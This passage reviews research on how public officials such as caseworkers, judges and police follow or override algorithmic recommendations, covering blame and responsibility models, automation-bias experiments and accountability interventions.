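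McLaughlin and Spiess offer two reasons why such penalties might exist. The first is institutional. A bad outcome attracts audits and complaints, which are harder to survive for someone who went against the advice. For example, a manager can explain a poor hire more easily if every test favoured the candidate. The second is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If people treat the recommended action as their starting point, a mistake made by departing from it feels like a loss. If losses count double, the extra penalty equals the original loss from the mistake. Halim could feel this penalty even if nobody found out, so the second reason concerns his felt responsibility more than blame by others.

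The two reasons have different implications for lenient recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess expect institutions to punish risky decisions made against safe advice much more than safe decisions made against risky advice. A doctor who orders a needless test against advice rarely faces a lawsuit, and a judge who jails a harmless defendant may face no scrutiny. If *m* is close to zero for this reason, a release recommendation leaves the threshold at 0.20. Fear of punishment for departing from the recommendation would then explain little of what happened in Kentucky. A judge's relief at sharing the blame would explain it better, and loss aversion could also account for it.

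The effort of departing from a recommendation could also lead an official to follow it. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a variant in which any departure takes effort, whether or not it turns out to be a mistake. The official may then follow a recommendation he knows is wrong, as Halim would if writing the note were burdensome enough. In Kentucky the effort was slight, because a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words such as "flight risk" on the telephone.

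Penalties for mistakes waste what the official knows. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with a case in which the official and the program each hold a separate piece of evidence, and only the two together determine whether release is right. If wrongful releases and wrongful detentions are equally costly, their formulas give the following error rates:

| How the official decides | Share of cases decided wrongly |
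|---|---|
| Alone, without a recommendation | 25% |
| With the recommendation, used only as information | 12.5% |
| Same, but never dares to release against advice to detain | About 19% |
| Never dares to depart from the recommendation at all | 25% |

In the last row, the city gains nothing from the software it paid for, because the program's evidence has only replaced the official's. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings a recommendation makes decisions worse than they would be without one. The distortion is greatest in doubtful cases. An official who is certain of the right answer has no mistake to fear, so in their main model he departs from the recommendation without hesitation. They suggest that the program withhold its recommendation when its confidence is low, so that the official has none to depart from.

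McLaughlin and Spiess concede that following a recommendation too readily can still do some good if the official's incentives were already poor. Albright's judge has such incentives, because only her wrongful releases are visible. Suppose the public would give a wrongful release a weight of 6, but fear for her career makes her give it 10. A release recommendation that lowers her weight to 6 corrects her decisions. If the public also gave it 10, the same recommendation would lead her to release people whom the public would rather detain.

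### The official as crumple zone

In the cases discussed so far, the official escapes some of the blame by following the software, but a person can also be blamed for the failure of a system over which they had limited control. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her use of the term, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology instead.

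One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automation disengaged, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The official French report listed the crew's responses among the causes, along with poor system feedback and training, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

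Elish traces part of this to certification. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself causes an accident, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

When a benefits office describes its software as mere support, a person is officially responsible for every wrong decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a decision-support tool for benefits caseworkers. A public algorithm register states that Avola takes no decisions automatically and that the caseworker has the final say. The caseworker must therefore recognise the system's errors, and the paper calls the assurance of human discretion "comforting but shaky". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly finds that putting a human in the loop shifts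 liability to users while providers disclaim downstream harms.

Elish does not think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the technicians largely escaped blame. They could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The machine had also plainly failed to work as designed, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, months of inquiry had assigned the fault to the manufacturer. The pilots of Flight 447, by contrast, had enough information to react, and the public learned of the disaster at once.

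These differences suggest when each account should hold. An official who follows a recommendation can expect to be shielded from blame if a known authority issued it, if he could not have seen that it was wrong, and if somebody investigates before the press reports the case. The Kentucky judges met at least the first condition. He is more likely to become the crumple zone if the tool is officially only an aid, if he had evidence against its output, and if the harm is sudden and public. Halim had the landlord's letter on file, so a reporter who found it could easily blame him.

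Applying Elish's argument to caseworkers extends it beyond her evidence. She studies a few accidents, most involving operators who had to intervene in an emergency, and she examines perceptions of blame in the United States, not legal liability. A caseworker with a queue of files is in a different position from a pilot in a stall, even if the press would treat them alike.

It may seem that an official who expects to take the blame anyway has every reason to resist the software. But his choice depends on the difference between the blame for following it and the blame for departing from it. The bail figures show how the accounts compare:

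| Situation | Cost to the official if a release goes wrong | Releases if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 10 | 0.20 |
| Release recommended, issuer shares the blame | 6 | 0.33 |
| Release recommended, official takes all the blame | 10 | 0.20 |
| Detention recommended, official releases anyway | 15 | 0.13 |

If an official expects to be the crumple zone, a recommendation to release does not make him more lenient, because it does not protect him from blame. He still has reason to fear releasing somebody against a recommendation to detain. Albright quotes a school therapist on this fear: "You have this thing telling you someone is high risk". With these figures, the software would move him only towards detention, whereas an official who expects protection would follow it towards either release or detention. Researchers could look for this difference by comparing offices that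 use the same tool but treat mistakes differently.

The crumple zone encourages independent judgement if people blame an official more for following a wrong output than for departing from a right one. That could happen if Halim's supervisor asked after every successful appeal whether he had read the uploads. Halim would also need time to read them. If the city punished him for unread files but kept his quota at sixty a day, he would be more anxious but no more careful. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that productivity targets and approval from superiors make it rational to rely on the machine.

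### Responsibility within the organisation

Halim did not choose the software, the threshold or the quota. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) argues that research on algorithms has paid too little attention to how organisations allocate these choices. It distinguishes organisational accountability, which covers liability, blame and burden across the whole arrangement, from organisational responsibility, which concerns who has which duties and choices. It also draws on earlier work that defines responsibility as an obligation to perform a task and accountability as liability for ensuring that the task is done. An organisation can delegate responsibility but usually not accountability. The city can give Halim the task of checking files, but it remains accountable if nobody can do that task in four minutes.

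Adensamer and colleagues describe three ways in which decision support can upset this allocation. In one, staff may acquire new tasks without the training for them. Halim learned to assess housing claims, and now he also has to judge whether a statistical model is working properly. In another, staff may remain answerable for results that they have no authority to change. Halim can override one refusal, but he cannot make the program prompt claimants to confirm that a register entry is current. They conclude that "responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making". This principle concerns how organisations ought to treat their staff, and Elish's cases show that the public does not always observe it.

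They call the remaining problem a "responsibility vacuum". Managers, developers, testers, auditors and caseworkers all contribute to a decision, but it is unclear who is responsible in a specific case. They distinguish this from the better-known problem of many hands, in which a group is clearly responsible but nobody can work out each member's share. In Dora's city, there would be a vacuum if the designer expected the city to keep the register current, the city expected caseworkers to spot old entries, and the caseworkers assumed that somebody had tested the program.

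A responsibility vacuum does more damage when software is involved. Adensamer and Klausner call the effect of one official's prejudices "retail bias" and the effect of applying a single flawed system to large groups "wholesale bias". The outdated entry for Dora's son looks like a one-off mistake to Halim, but if the program treats all entries as current, it makes the same mistake with every household that an adult child has recently left. Each caseworker sees only a few of these files, so only someone whose job is to review all of them can see the pattern.

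Adensamer and colleagues worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour on guidelines and a prototype tool called VERA to find such gaps in advance. An organisation enters into VERA who performs each task, who must solve problems and bear their consequences, who may halt the system or correct its data, and who can complain to whom. VERA then lists tasks that nobody performs, evaluators with conflicts of interest, missing complaint channels, and people who are responsible for something they have no authority to change. For Dora's city, it might show that Halim answers for wrong refusals but cannot correct the register or report a recurring error to the designer.

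It is uncertain how useful a map of duties is, because the pandemic prevented the planned case studies and Adensamer and colleagues relied instead on comments from academics and from representatives of Austrian employers and workers. A map also doesn't change incentives, so Halim would still save ten minutes by not checking. The city might even fill a responsibility vacuum simply by naming Halim as the person responsible, which would officially make him the crumple zone. It could avoid this by also giving him the power and enough time to correct the register.

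## Experiments on whether officials follow algorithmic advice

Nobody can observe what an official who used the software would have decided on the same case without it. Experimenters therefore give the same case to many people and randomly vary the output each person sees. The average difference between the groups' decisions measures the output's effect. The meaning of that effect depends on whether the comparison group sees no output, the same advice from a human expert, or an output that supports the opposite decision. Researchers have used all three comparisons, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between their findings.

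### A low score and a good report

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, compared advice from an algorithm with advice from human experts in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played school board members and had to choose which of three teachers, all hired for a trial year, to let go. The participants in studies 1 and 2 were ordinary citizens, who were suitable because lay people sit on Dutch school boards. Study 3 repeated the task with civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies.

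Participants saw a table with a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher, which was positive, mixed or negative. The table also showed a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well each teacher would perform. The researchers described this score as 95 percent accurate. About half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced it, and the rest read that consultants had.

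The three scores were 4, 6 and 8. The teacher with the 4 always had the positive or mixed evaluation rather than the negative one, so participants had to decide which source to believe. The task imitates the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher with a good reputation who lost her job because of an algorithmic score. Participants counted as following the score if they ended the contract of the teacher with the 4. If people defer to machines simply because they are machines, they should follow the score more often when they think an algorithm produced it.

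| | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the experts' score | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, citizens, February 2020 | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58 to 1.58) |
| Study 2, citizens, March 2020 | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75 to 1.80) |
| Study 3, civil servants, February 2021 | 1,345 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34 to 0.83) |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in any of their three studies. In studies 1 and 2, whether the score came from an algorithm or from experts made no statistically significant difference to how often participants followed it. In study 3, the civil servants followed the algorithm's score significantly less often than they followed the experts'. In every group, between 77 and 89 percent of participants dropped the teacher with the worst written evaluation, whatever her score.

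Across the two citizen studies, which had 1,509 participants in total, 11.1 percent followed the algorithm and 10.5 percent followed the experts. The 95 percent interval for the algorithm figure runs from about 8 to about 15 percent. Citizens are therefore unlikely to defer much more to the algorithm than to experts in this task, but they may defer slightly more.

### What "no difference from human advice" means

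These participants deferred to a machine no more than to a human expert. The score may still have influenced them, but the published results can't show whether it did, because no group decided without one. If only 2 percent of participants would have dropped the teacher with the 4 had they seen no scores, the score raised that share to about 11 percent, whoever produced it. If 11 percent would have dropped her anyway, the score had no net effect.

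Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had good reason to compare algorithmic advice with human advice. Earlier experiments had compared algorithmic advice with no advice, so any effect they found might have come from professional advice in general. But a public body that wants to use the result has to know what its software will replace. If a city used to pay a consultant to rate claims and now uses a program, the finding suggests that caseworkers will treat the ratings much as before. If the caseworkers had no ratings before, the finding doesn't show how many decisions will change.

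Decisions about the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation, offer a partial clue to whether the scores had any influence. In study 3, her evaluation was always mixed, while the teacher with the 4 always had the best one. Civil servants who ignored the scores should therefore have dropped the third teacher more often than the teacher with the 4. When they believed that experts had produced the scores, they dropped her slightly less often (7.5 versus 8.6 percent), which hints at a small influence. With the algorithm's scores, they dropped her slightly more often (6.0 versus 4.8 percent). These differences are tiny, and careless answers could explain some of them, so they are a poor substitute for a comparison with a group that saw no scores.

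It is also unclear whether participants were right to override the score, because the task had no correct answer to check against. A personnel officer's remarks contradicted the score, but the tool's stated accuracy of 95 percent gave participants who believed it some reason to follow the score. The high override rates could reflect sound professional judgement, disbelief in the stated accuracy, or a preference for words over numbers.

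Alon-Barkat and Busuioc themselves warn against ruling out automation bias in government. The classic findings of automation bias come from aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable automation every day and have learned to trust it. Only 21 percent of the citizens in the algorithm groups said they knew that public bodies used algorithms. Officials might defer to algorithms more as they gain experience with tools that usually work.

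### How a score changes the weight given to risk

Experiments with a control group that sees no score have found that scores influence decisions, including those of officials. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) cites one in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a defendant of low socioeconomic status and less likely to imprison one of high status. A simple comparison of decisions cannot show whether the assessment changed how risky the judges thought each defendant was or made them give risk more weight than other considerations.

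Green and Chen ran an experiment with 2,140 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of these, 1,040 took part in a bail setting, about releasing or detaining defendants before trial, and 1,100 in a loan setting, about government loans for home improvements. Both settings involve weighing risk against other aims, such as a defendant's liberty or support for poor households. Half the participants saw a statistical model's risk prediction, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, without a recommendation.

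Asking people to estimate a risk before they decide would make them think about risk, with or without a score. Green and Chen therefore divided the work. A quarter of the participants only estimated risks, and the others only made decisions about the same people. The average estimate for each defendant or applicant then stood in for the risk that the decision-makers perceived. The model for the decisions was, apart from terms for repeated answers,

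log-odds of a negative decision = *a* + *b* × *r* + *S* × (*c* + *d* × *r*)

Here a negative decision is detention or the rejection of a loan, *r* is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and *S* is 1 for participants who saw the score and 0 for the others. If the score affected decisions only by changing people's risk estimates, *c* and *d* would be zero. For loans, *a* was −4.15, *b* 0.60, *c* 0.74 and *d* 0.05. At a perceived risk of 30 percent, the log-odds of rejection were therefore −2.35 without the score and −1.46 with it, which correspond to probabilities of 8.7 and 18.8 percent. Participants who saw the score were thus about twice as likely to reject an applicant whom both groups were presumed to find equally risky.

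The bail results had a different shape. The score made participants more sensitive to differences in risk, which helped some defendants and hurt others:

| Perceived risk | Chance of detention without the score | Chance of detention with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 22% |
| 60% | 70% | 79% |

In the loan setting, the score made participants' predictions more accurate and lowered their average estimate of risk from 38.5 to 24.3 percent, yet the rejection rate barely changed, from 22.1 to 23.1 percent. In Green and Chen's simulations, rejections would have fallen to 14.9 percent if the score had changed only the estimates. Participants who saw the score also became more cautious about risk, which offset that reduction. In the bail setting, detention fell for both Black and white defendants, but the change in how participants weighed risk widened the gap between the two groups from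 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Participants did not seem to notice these effects, as those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

Differences in attention to the score, rather than a change in priorities, may explain part of the loan result. Participants who estimated risks could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they had a reason to study the score. If those who made decisions paid less attention to it, they continued to see applicants as riskier than the estimates suggest. They would then look more cautious even though their priorities had not changed. This cannot fully explain the result, because decisions did respond to the predictions, and applicants whose estimated risk fell more also tended to fare better. But the size of the effect depends on the assumption that both groups read the score in the same way, which the experiment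 did not test directly.

If Green and Chen are right, predictions and recommendations are harder to separate than the theory suggests. In the simple bail model, a prediction changes the official's estimate of *p*, and the threshold for release moves only when blame or the perceived harm of detention changes. In Green and Chen's study, a prediction alone seems to have moved the threshold too. Blame is an unlikely cause, since an anonymous online worker has no reputation to protect. They connect the effect with older findings that people act more cautiously after being reminded of a risk. Seeing "20 percent" on his screen might make Halim stricter even if he had already guessed 20 percent himself.

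The participants were lay people, and Green and Chen accept that officials' training and professional identity could change the results, but they say that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases in other experiments. The results are therefore a reason for an agency to test a tool on its actual users before adopting it, but the percentages would poorly predict behavior in a particular court or benefits office.

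### Advice that fits a stereotype

Officials may follow automated outputs selectively. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen found a sign of this among lay people predicting defendants' behaviour. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, those participants followed the algorithm more closely when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested selective adherence in studies 2 and 3 by varying one teacher's surname. In one version, all three teachers had typical Dutch surnames. In the other, the teacher with a score of 4 was called El Amrani, a name common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent.

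| | Dropped the teacher with the 4: Dutch name | Dropped the teacher with the 4: Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, all (792 citizens) | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Study 2, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Study 2, experts' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Study 3, all (1,203 civil servants) | 8.3% | 5.0% |

In study 2, the odds of dismissal were 1.5 times as high for the teacher with the Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count this as support for selective adherence, but the statistical evidence is modest. The difference is significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone (*p* = 0.042, compared with 0.083 in a two-sided test). The one-sided test is defensible because they had registered the prediction beforehand.

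Most of the difference also comes from participants who thought experts had produced the score. Among those who saw an algorithm's score, the gap was one percentage point. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected algorithms to worsen the bias by making prejudice seem objective, but they found no sign of that. They also could not show that algorithms reduce the bias, because the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

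Another problem is that El Amrani always had the lowest score. Participants may have trusted a low score more when it was hers, which would be selective adherence, or they may have been more willing to dismiss her whatever her score. The experiment needed a version in which El Amrani had the score of 8 to distinguish these explanations. She loses her job under either one, but removing the score would help her only under the first.

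In study 3 the pattern reversed, and civil servants were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this mainly to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused many families with foreign roots of fraud after an algorithm flagged them. The government had resigned over it a few weeks before the survey. A third of the participants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. The scandal would explain both results of study 3, since it gave civil servants a reason to distrust algorithms and to watch for ethnic discrimination.

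One comparison supports the first half of this account. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 percent followed the algorithm and 8.8 percent followed the experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But civil servants were not randomly assigned to this group, and those who follow the news may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

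Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider two other explanations. Training might make civil servants less prejudiced than citizens, but they doubt this because other research has found discrimination among officials. Or participants might have given the answer that looked good, particularly as a panel with links to the government had invited them. The studies cannot show which explanation is right, because citizens were surveyed before the scandal and civil servants after it. Surveying civil servants before the scandal, or citizens after it, would have helped. Even if the scandal was the cause, nobody knows how long its effect lasted.

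### Advice that fits professional judgement

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested a different kind of fit, between the advice and officers' experience-based judgement. The experiment presented Dutch police officers with a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case the offenders had fled, and the officer had to choose one of two places to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

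The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which of the two places they would choose based on experience. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, they would choose the one near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The system randomly recommended either the expected place or the other one, and gave a short explanation in some cases. The final sample was 124 officers, who judged 294 cases and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

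| Recommendation | Average trust without explanation | Average trust with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted recommendations more when they matched professional judgement, by an estimated 0.38 points (*p* = 0.003), and were more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not trust AI blindly but are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports their existing beliefs.

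They also write that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought", but their figures don't support so strong a claim. Average trust in the unexpected recommendations was still above 4, the middle of the scale. The effect on behaviour also looks small. By the published coefficients, 0.38 points more trust would raise the chance of following a recommendation by only about two percentage points, from 57 to 59 percent. They tested how trust in a recommendation related to following it, but did not directly compare how often officers followed expected and unexpected advice.

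The same coefficients suggest that the system had some influence. They imply that officers followed its recommendation in about 58 percent of cases. The system recommended the unexpected place slightly more often than the expected one, so officers who ignored it and leaned towards the expected place would have agreed with it in at most half of the cases. This is a rough calculation from published averages. Measuring the influence directly would require a comparison group of officers who received no recommendation. The experiment originally had such a group, and Selten (2021) planned to make this comparison in the master's thesis behind the article. The article leaves the group out because it could not be used to test the researchers' registered hypotheses.

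Explanations made no significant difference to trust. The estimated gain was 0.13 points, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 0.13 to a gain of 0.40, so there might be a modest benefit that would show up in a larger sample. The content of the explanations may also matter, since the reason given for the place near the motorway was that robbers often flee by motorway, which the officers already knew.

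Citizens seem to react differently. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) found that explanations in any form strengthened citizens' trust in police recommendations, perhaps because people appreciate the effort. For an official who is supposed to catch errors, more trust is an improvement only if the output is reliable. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested explanations of a predictive policing system on lay users and 12 retired Dutch officers. Combining text and visual explanations raised the officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. Twelve officers are too few to establish much, and the researchers recruited retired ones partly because serving officers hesitated to take part amid the debate about the European AI Act.

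### Overriding often without catching the bias

Officials who often override algorithmic outputs may still fail to override the bad ones. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined this in an experiment on discrimination, in which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some participants used a system designed to be fair and others used a biased one. The researchers followed the experiment with interviews and workshops.

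The Commission's accounts of the result differ in emphasis. The EU Policy Lab (2025) writes that overseers were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the system was programmed for fairness. In an earlier summary, the EU Policy Lab (2024) writes that they largely ignored the advice. Both can be true if the overseers followed fair and biased recommendations at the same low rate. The advice still had some effect, because the fair system reduced but did not eliminate gender bias in decisions.

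An equal rate is worrying because it means the overseer rejects good advice as often as bad. If she rejects 60 of 100 fair recommendations and 60 of 100 biased ones, a monitoring report that gave only her 60 percent override rate would not show this, and her judgement would look independent. The subjects were private professionals, and banks and employers have different duties and incentives from public authorities, so the experiment is more a warning for government than evidence about it. The result is also consistent with a concern that Selten and colleagues raise about the officers in their study, that people who rely on their own judgement will correct only the system errors they do not share.

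### What a survey leaves out

The participants in these surveys judged invented cases. Unlike Halim, they did not have sixty files a day, a manager or a claimant who might lose her flat. These omissions matter because each removes a reason an official is supposed to follow algorithmic advice.

Checking the score took almost no effort in the teacher task because the evidence against it was in the same small table. Halim, by contrast, would have to find the landlord's letter among forty pages. The task therefore tested whether people believe a machine over evidence they have just read. It did not test for omission errors or whether people would look for the evidence themselves, which is where the attention theory predicts problems. Officials in a busy office would probably defer to the algorithm more than participants did in these experiments.

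Green and Chen's decision-makers worked faster, making 30 decisions in a session that averaged 19 minutes, including instructions. But one session is too short to form a habit of skipping checks. For this reason, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call for research on repeated use, as do Selten and colleagues.

It is harder to guess how a supervisor would have changed the results, since a manager can push officials towards the output or away from it. The lack of consequences could also work either way. A participant who risks nothing by contesting a score may contest it more freely than an official who fears blame, but he also has less reason to think hard about the teacher. The surveys largely do not test theories of diffused responsibility, because the participants had little responsibility to shift.

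Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running the experiment inside a real institution. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) sets out statistical methods for such experiments and applies them to a pretrial risk assessment. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions. These experiments are harder to arrange than surveys because a court or office has to randomize who receives an output.

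Studies of real work can also reveal overlooked features of a survey's design. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of American caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. The lowest score in the Dutch teacher experiments was 4 out of 10, and participants might have overridden a 1 less readily.

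## Experiments on responsibility, accountability and ways to reduce overreliance

Some studies have varied responsibility directly, which the teacher and police experiments did not. They changed how much choice people had when working with a machine, what they were held accountable for, or what an evaluator could see of their work. The participants were mostly students, online workers and pilots, so the percentages may not apply to a benefits office.

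### Felt responsibility when a machine narrows the choice

In *Don't blame me*, a February 2026 study, 274 online participants watched a simulated delivery drone on ten flights. On each flight the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system supported them by greying out actions it classed as unsafe. It left six, four, two or one action available, depending on the group. On the last flight every action led to a crash, so all participants had a failure to judge.

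The participants then rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. This measures felt responsibility, one of the four meanings of responsibility. Nobody else judged the participants, so the study cannot show whether a supervisor, a court or a newspaper would have blamed them less.

Felt responsibility differed strongly between the groups (*H* = 98.87 in a rank-based test, *p* < 0.001). People with a single action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and these three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups, and ratings of the system's responsibility differed only between the groups with one and six actions.

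On the last flight, participants with six actions felt more responsible for the crash than participants with one, although neither group could have prevented it and their causal contribution was the same. Presumably, those with six actions believed that another choice would have helped.

On this evidence, Halim would still feel responsible for refusing Dora's claim, because he can untick the box. But the drone system removed options rather than recommending one, and its users had no queue of files. The researchers also warn against "pseudo-choices", alternatives that appear on the screen but cannot solve the problem. This is probably why participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. If unticking the box means writing a note and arguing with a supervisor, Halim may come to see it as a pseudo-choice too.

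In this experiment, limiting the choice improved accuracy, and so made the drone safer, only when a single action remained. That was also the only restriction that made the drone's overseers feel less responsible.

### Answering for accuracy

Psychologists were already asking in the 1990s whether people hand responsibility to automation. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the end of that decade, describes a flight simulation with 80 students, half of whom had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid did not announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Overall, though, the aid raised correct responses from about 84% to 89%.

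Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for errors of omission and 0.66 for errors of commission. But they rated their agreement after the task, so heavy reliance on the aid may have caused the feeling rather than resulted from it.

If people make errors because they hand responsibility to an automated system, holding them responsible should prevent some of those errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people who had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. This is probably because people who expect to defend a decision check the other instruments before making it.

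*Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a less encouraging result for professional pilots flying simulated flights in modern cockpits. Accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference to the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been the more careful pilots.

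There is little later research. In a thesis, Wilkins cites the 2000 result and one from 2017 as evidence that accountability improves performance, but finds surprisingly little work on people who use automation. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested a weak form of accountability in a simulated hiring task with an AI dashboard. They told some participants that they were responsible for the decision and others that the system could make errors. The warning about errors led people to verify more, but the reminder of responsibility did not. The reminder may have failed because nobody was going to question these participants about a particular applicant.

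What people answer for also matters. Psychologists have often preferred accountability for the process ("did you think about this properly?") to accountability for the outcome ("were you right?"). *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* qualifies this view with results from a ten-month tournament of more than a thousand forecasters. Those who answered for outcomes became more accurate than those who answered for their process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability was better at helping people share useful knowledge. The forecasters did not work with an algorithm, and they eventually learned whether they had been right. Halim's office rarely gets such feedback, so it could hardly judge him by outcomes unless it re-examined a sample of his files.

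The most relevant test for government would be the one Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* They planned to repeat their Dutch survey and tell randomly chosen participants, before they decided, that they would have to account for the decision, to see whether this weakens selective adherence. Their conference abstract reports no results, and none seem to have appeared since.

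### When an evaluator can see the reliance

A manager who worries about rubber-stamping might record how often each caseworker agrees with the software. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested how this kind of visibility affects people doing paid work. He hired freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, and analysed the results of 449. Each worker chose a category, then saw an AI recommendation. If the two differed, the worker could keep the first answer or switch. The workers knew that the AI was right 85 percent of the time.

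A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and a better score raised their chance of a second job at double the pay. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For the rest, she also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew which group they were in, and knew that Almog had told the specialist to judge how accurate they would be on the same task in future.

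| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the two answers differed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% (difference not significant) |
| Correct at the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Almog explains the loss with a threshold. A worker who wants only to be accurate should switch whenever she is less than 85 percent sure of her own answer. If she expects the evaluator to dislike reliance, she lowers that threshold. If it falls to 75 percent, for example, a worker who is 80 percent sure keeps her own answer and gives up five percentage points of expected accuracy to look independent.

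Almog found no sign that visibility made workers more selective, so that they stopped following bad recommendations but kept following good ones. In a simulation, he randomly cancelled 14 percent of the switches made by workers whose reliance was hidden. Their average gain from the AI fell to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by workers whose reliance was visible.

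Almog also tried to reassure some workers by telling them that the specialist already knew of their good record, but they avoided the AI just as much. Their fear had some basis. When Almog later paid returning workers to pick accurate colleagues, these workers marked down a colleague slightly more for adopting three extra recommendations than for giving one wrong answer.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, uses "synergy" only for cases in which a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. In Almog's study, 24.7 percent of workers matched or exceeded the AI's accuracy when their reliance on it was hidden, compared with 18.5 percent when it was visible.

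This pressure runs opposite to the one in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, where institutions punish officials for departing from a recommendation. Both can exist, and a caseworker's behaviour will depend on which one his superiors apply. If Halim's manager praises high override rates, Halim can raise his own by contesting good outputs, since there are far more of them than bad ones. This would do less harm with a poor tool. If the AI had been right less often than the workers, the same indiscriminate drop in reliance would have made them more accurate.

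The workers in Almog's experiment sorted images whose true categories were known, and their answers had no serious consequences for anyone. Even so, the experiment gives a good reason not to judge officials by agreement rates alone, because workers who were accountable only for their accuracy did better than those who were also accountable for something else.

### Recording one's own judgment first

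Almog's workers had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, a procedure that researchers often propose as a remedy for overreliance. It prevents the machine's answer from anchoring theirs and makes any disagreement obvious. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that compels people to think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such functions can reduce overreliance, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which is mainly about AI systems that audit software, also lists deciding first among the measures that reduce overreliance in people.

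Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer may instead make them rely on it too little, perhaps because they feel bound to defend an answer they have written down. All of Almog's workers decided first, so his experiment cannot show the effect of the order. But even when nobody could see how much they relied on the AI, they kept their own answer in 36 percent of disagreements, although the AI was right far more often than they were. They would have been more accurate if they had always switched.

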